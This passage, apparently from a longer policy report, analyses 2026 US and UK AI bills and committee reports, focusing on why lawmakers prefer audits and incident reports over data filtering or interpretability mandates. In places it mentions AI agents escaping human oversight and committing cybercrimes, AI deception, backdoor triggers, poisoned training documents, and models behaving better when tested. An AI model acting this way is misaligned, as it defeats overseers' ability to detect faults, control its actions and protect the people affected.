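| Anthropic's proposal | None | None; outside tests for four risks | Company proposal |

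Blackburn's draft comes closest to requiring curation, since a developer that could not get a licence for a work would have to leave it out. But removal would depend on who owned the work, so a novelist could withdraw her books while a virology paper under an open licence stayed in. S. 2938 goes furthest on access, because officials with the data and parameters could search the data for dangerous biology or study the model's activations, but it does not require developers to do either.

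Even the most restrictive bills require neither curated training data nor interpretable reasoning. They regulate what an AI system can do and whether people can stop it. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress had set up a safety agency. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their systems down.

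### How a duty of care could lead to filtering

A duty of care might require curation without mentioning it. American courts often ask whether a careful company would have taken a precaution, and a well-known formula from Judge Learned Hand, dating from 1947, treats the company as negligent if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a developer spent $100 million training an open-weight model without filtering its data. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter added at most 0.83 per cent to the computation, which here would cost about $830,000. Suppose also, using invented figures, that filtering would have reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The expected benefit would have been $1 million, more than the filter's cost, so leaving it out was careless.

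The developer would reply that the burden of filtering should include everything useful the model would have failed to learn, such as medicine and ordinary biology. The victims would also have to prove that the lack of a filter contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the attacker could have found the same papers in a library. A court would normally hear the case only after a disaster, but the duty could change behaviour sooner if insurers or company lawyers began asking why a developer had not used a cheap filter.

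How far this argument would apply depends on the wording. For example, a duty owed only to customers might not protect the victims of a biological attack, who may never have used the model.

### Allies who want different amounts of law

Disclosure has supporters on both sides. Beyer told Bloomberg Government that he wanted to avoid both the EU's "heavy-touch" approach and "the Wild West". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Mental Health America and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) have endorsed H.R. 8094. The three have different reasons to want it. An actor may want to know whether a model learned from her performances, while a mental health charity may care more about how a chatbot answers someone in distress. If the bill required developers to filter training data, the three groups would have to agree on what to remove.

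By September, ARI was asking for much more. A letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The signatories wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, require independent audits and leave states free to go further. They included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

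The letter cites the summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. It does not mention the content of training data or ask for interpretability. It describes its requests as a minimum, and a government agency with the power to set standards could include a filter for dangerous biology among them. Still, legislators have heard far more organised demand for audits than for curated training data or interpretable reasoning.

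### The fight over state laws

Much of the argument in Washington has been about whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces the administration's attempts to pre-empt state laws, or override them with federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as already overridden where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

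The FTC would also write the rules under H.R. 8094. Commissioners who held this view might interpret "sufficiently detailed summary" as loosely as the bill allows.

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower version in H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

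This could block a milder state rule on curation while leaving a stricter one in place. A state law requiring developers to say whether they had filtered dangerous biology from their data might count as risk transparency and be blocked. A state law requiring them to filter it might stand, because it does not clearly belong to any of the three areas, even though it would cost developers more and raise harder free-speech questions.

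Trahan's revision, which she summarised on 19 November, would avoid this by setting a federal floor that overrides weaker state laws but leaves stronger ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Her version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to create its own successors with little human involvement (recursive self-improvement).

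Industry objects that a federal floor leaves companies facing many sets of rules. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports the reply of Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who thinks Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as they usually do. Schruers's example is a good one, but it involves two duties that conflict, which is rarely true of two duties to describe the same dataset.

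### A president who rejects guardrails

The White House has opposed even modest state rules on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. A state House committee passed the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the administration wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the state senate.

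The administration may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. But Trump later posted, in September, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. If every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans to survive a veto.

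Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that promotes action on AI risk, thinks whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might win large majorities in both parties. He does not list training data or interpretability. Beyer now has a better chance of getting a hearing for his disclosure bill, because his party will run the committees and he co-chairs a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. The president is still likely to veto anything he sees as slowing the industry.

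### Funding interpretability instead of requiring it

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and said this makes AI hard to use in defence and other fields where mistakes can kill people. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It also recommended minimum quality standards for scientific data used in training, mainly to make American models more useful to science.

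This fits the state of the methods, since a research programme can begin before anyone knows what a law should require companies to do. The programme could also fund blind tests with planted faults.

According to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, the US government's AI standards centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre is one of several bodies that could fund interpretability research, so its budget does not show how much the US spends on that research. But it suggests that the government would have trouble checking compliance if Congress passed a demanding law.

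### What the Commons committee recommended

The UK has a better-funded institute but no law on frontier AI. The cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation to see new models before release. The MPs list ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to access models, verify safety claims independently and halt unsafe releases.

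The House of Commons select committee's main recommendation is an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator, separate from the institute, could require outside verification, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release or suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute.

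None of the ten gaps is about the content of training data or the ability to trace a model's computation. One gap, "controls on internal deployment, training, and enforceable containment", does mention training, but it concerns systems that misbehave while the developer is still building or testing them. The committee's remedy is the power to pause the work. A developer could still train on virology papers under these controls if the regulator thought the training run was safe.

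Both requirements could come in through the committee's other recommendations. The committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's parameters, and filtered pretraining data is the safeguard that has best withstood hostile retraining in public experiments. The power to verify safety claims could let an outside evaluator use hidden documents to test a developer's claim that it had filtered its data. The AI Security Institute helped run both the biology-filtering experiment and the study of poisoned documents, so ministers could ask it for advice.

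The committee wants evaluators to have "meaningful" access, a term that would need a clearer definition. It might mean a chat window without the usual safeguards, or it might include the model's activations. An evaluator with only the chat window could not test an interpretability claim.

The MPs' hearings concentrated on testing and incidents. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that, before summoning the companies, the committee said it would examine compulsory safety testing and the reporting of serious incidents, including deception by AI systems. In October an OpenAI executive told the MPs that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't refuse enough" and had not made enough progress on alignment. An Anthropic executive said it was possible that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. LBC's *OpenAI 'not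 racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports no discussion of filtering or interpretability, although Anthropic had published its own experiment the year before on filtering out weapons knowledge.

### Human rights and the prime minister's guardrails

A second parliamentary committee came closer to describing the problems that curated training data and interpretable reasoning are meant to solve. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, warned that models reproduce the biases in their training data. It also heard evidence about language models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

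The committee's remedies are broader. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* says the committee wants a single oversight body that can set codes of practice and impose sanctions, and a duty on everyone in the supply chain to check for unacceptable risks to human rights. The duty would apply to design and development, so it could require a company to check a dataset for bias before training a hiring tool. It would do less about knowledge of pathogens, which is more a danger to public safety than a source of discrimination.

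The government has not committed to the Commons committee's bill. Ministers normally reply to such reports within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs on 30 November that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that he wants other countries to accept during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. They cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI from bad actors.

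Under the guardrail on control, people should be able to "tell when it is going wrong and step in". Interpretability would help with that, and so would a monitor that reads chains of thought or watches what an agent does. The statement does not specify which method to use, and it mentions no rule on training data. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those could be more specific.

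### Why legislators prefer tests and reports

In May 2024, British MPs called the "black box" perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI. Their inquiry, described in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that if nobody can view a model's chain of reasoning, regulators need stronger tests of its outputs. The committee's chairman, Greg Clark, added that biases might not be detectable in the way developers build a model.

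This approach is sensible within limits. A test can show that a loan model treats two similar applicants differently, even if nobody knows why, and it still works when developers change their methods. It works less well against a fault that only a trigger phrase sets off, or against a model that behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Output tests can substitute for understanding a model mainly when the model behaves the same way outside the test.

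Legislators also worry that regulation will slow growth. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer said that the US fears falling behind China, while the UK fears impeding growth and points to the damage regulation has done in Europe. The peer supported regulation and was criticising this reluctance. A duty to publish a summary is easier to defend against such fears than a duty to retrain a model.

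Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from xAI and the US Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice, the kind of duty that companies find cheapest to meet. Broadband Breakfast quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

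The incidents of 2026 led legislators towards audits, emergency powers and compulsory reports instead. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, the obvious questions are who knew, how soon they reported it and who could have stopped it, and a bill can assign a duty for each. It is much harder to regulate the training data behind the agent's behaviour when investigators have not established which part of the training was responsible. Mandatory incident reports might change that if they required developers to keep the relevant training records and give investigators access to them. Crowell & Moring say Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report losses of control and failures of critical safeguards, so requiring them to preserve training records too would be a small addition.
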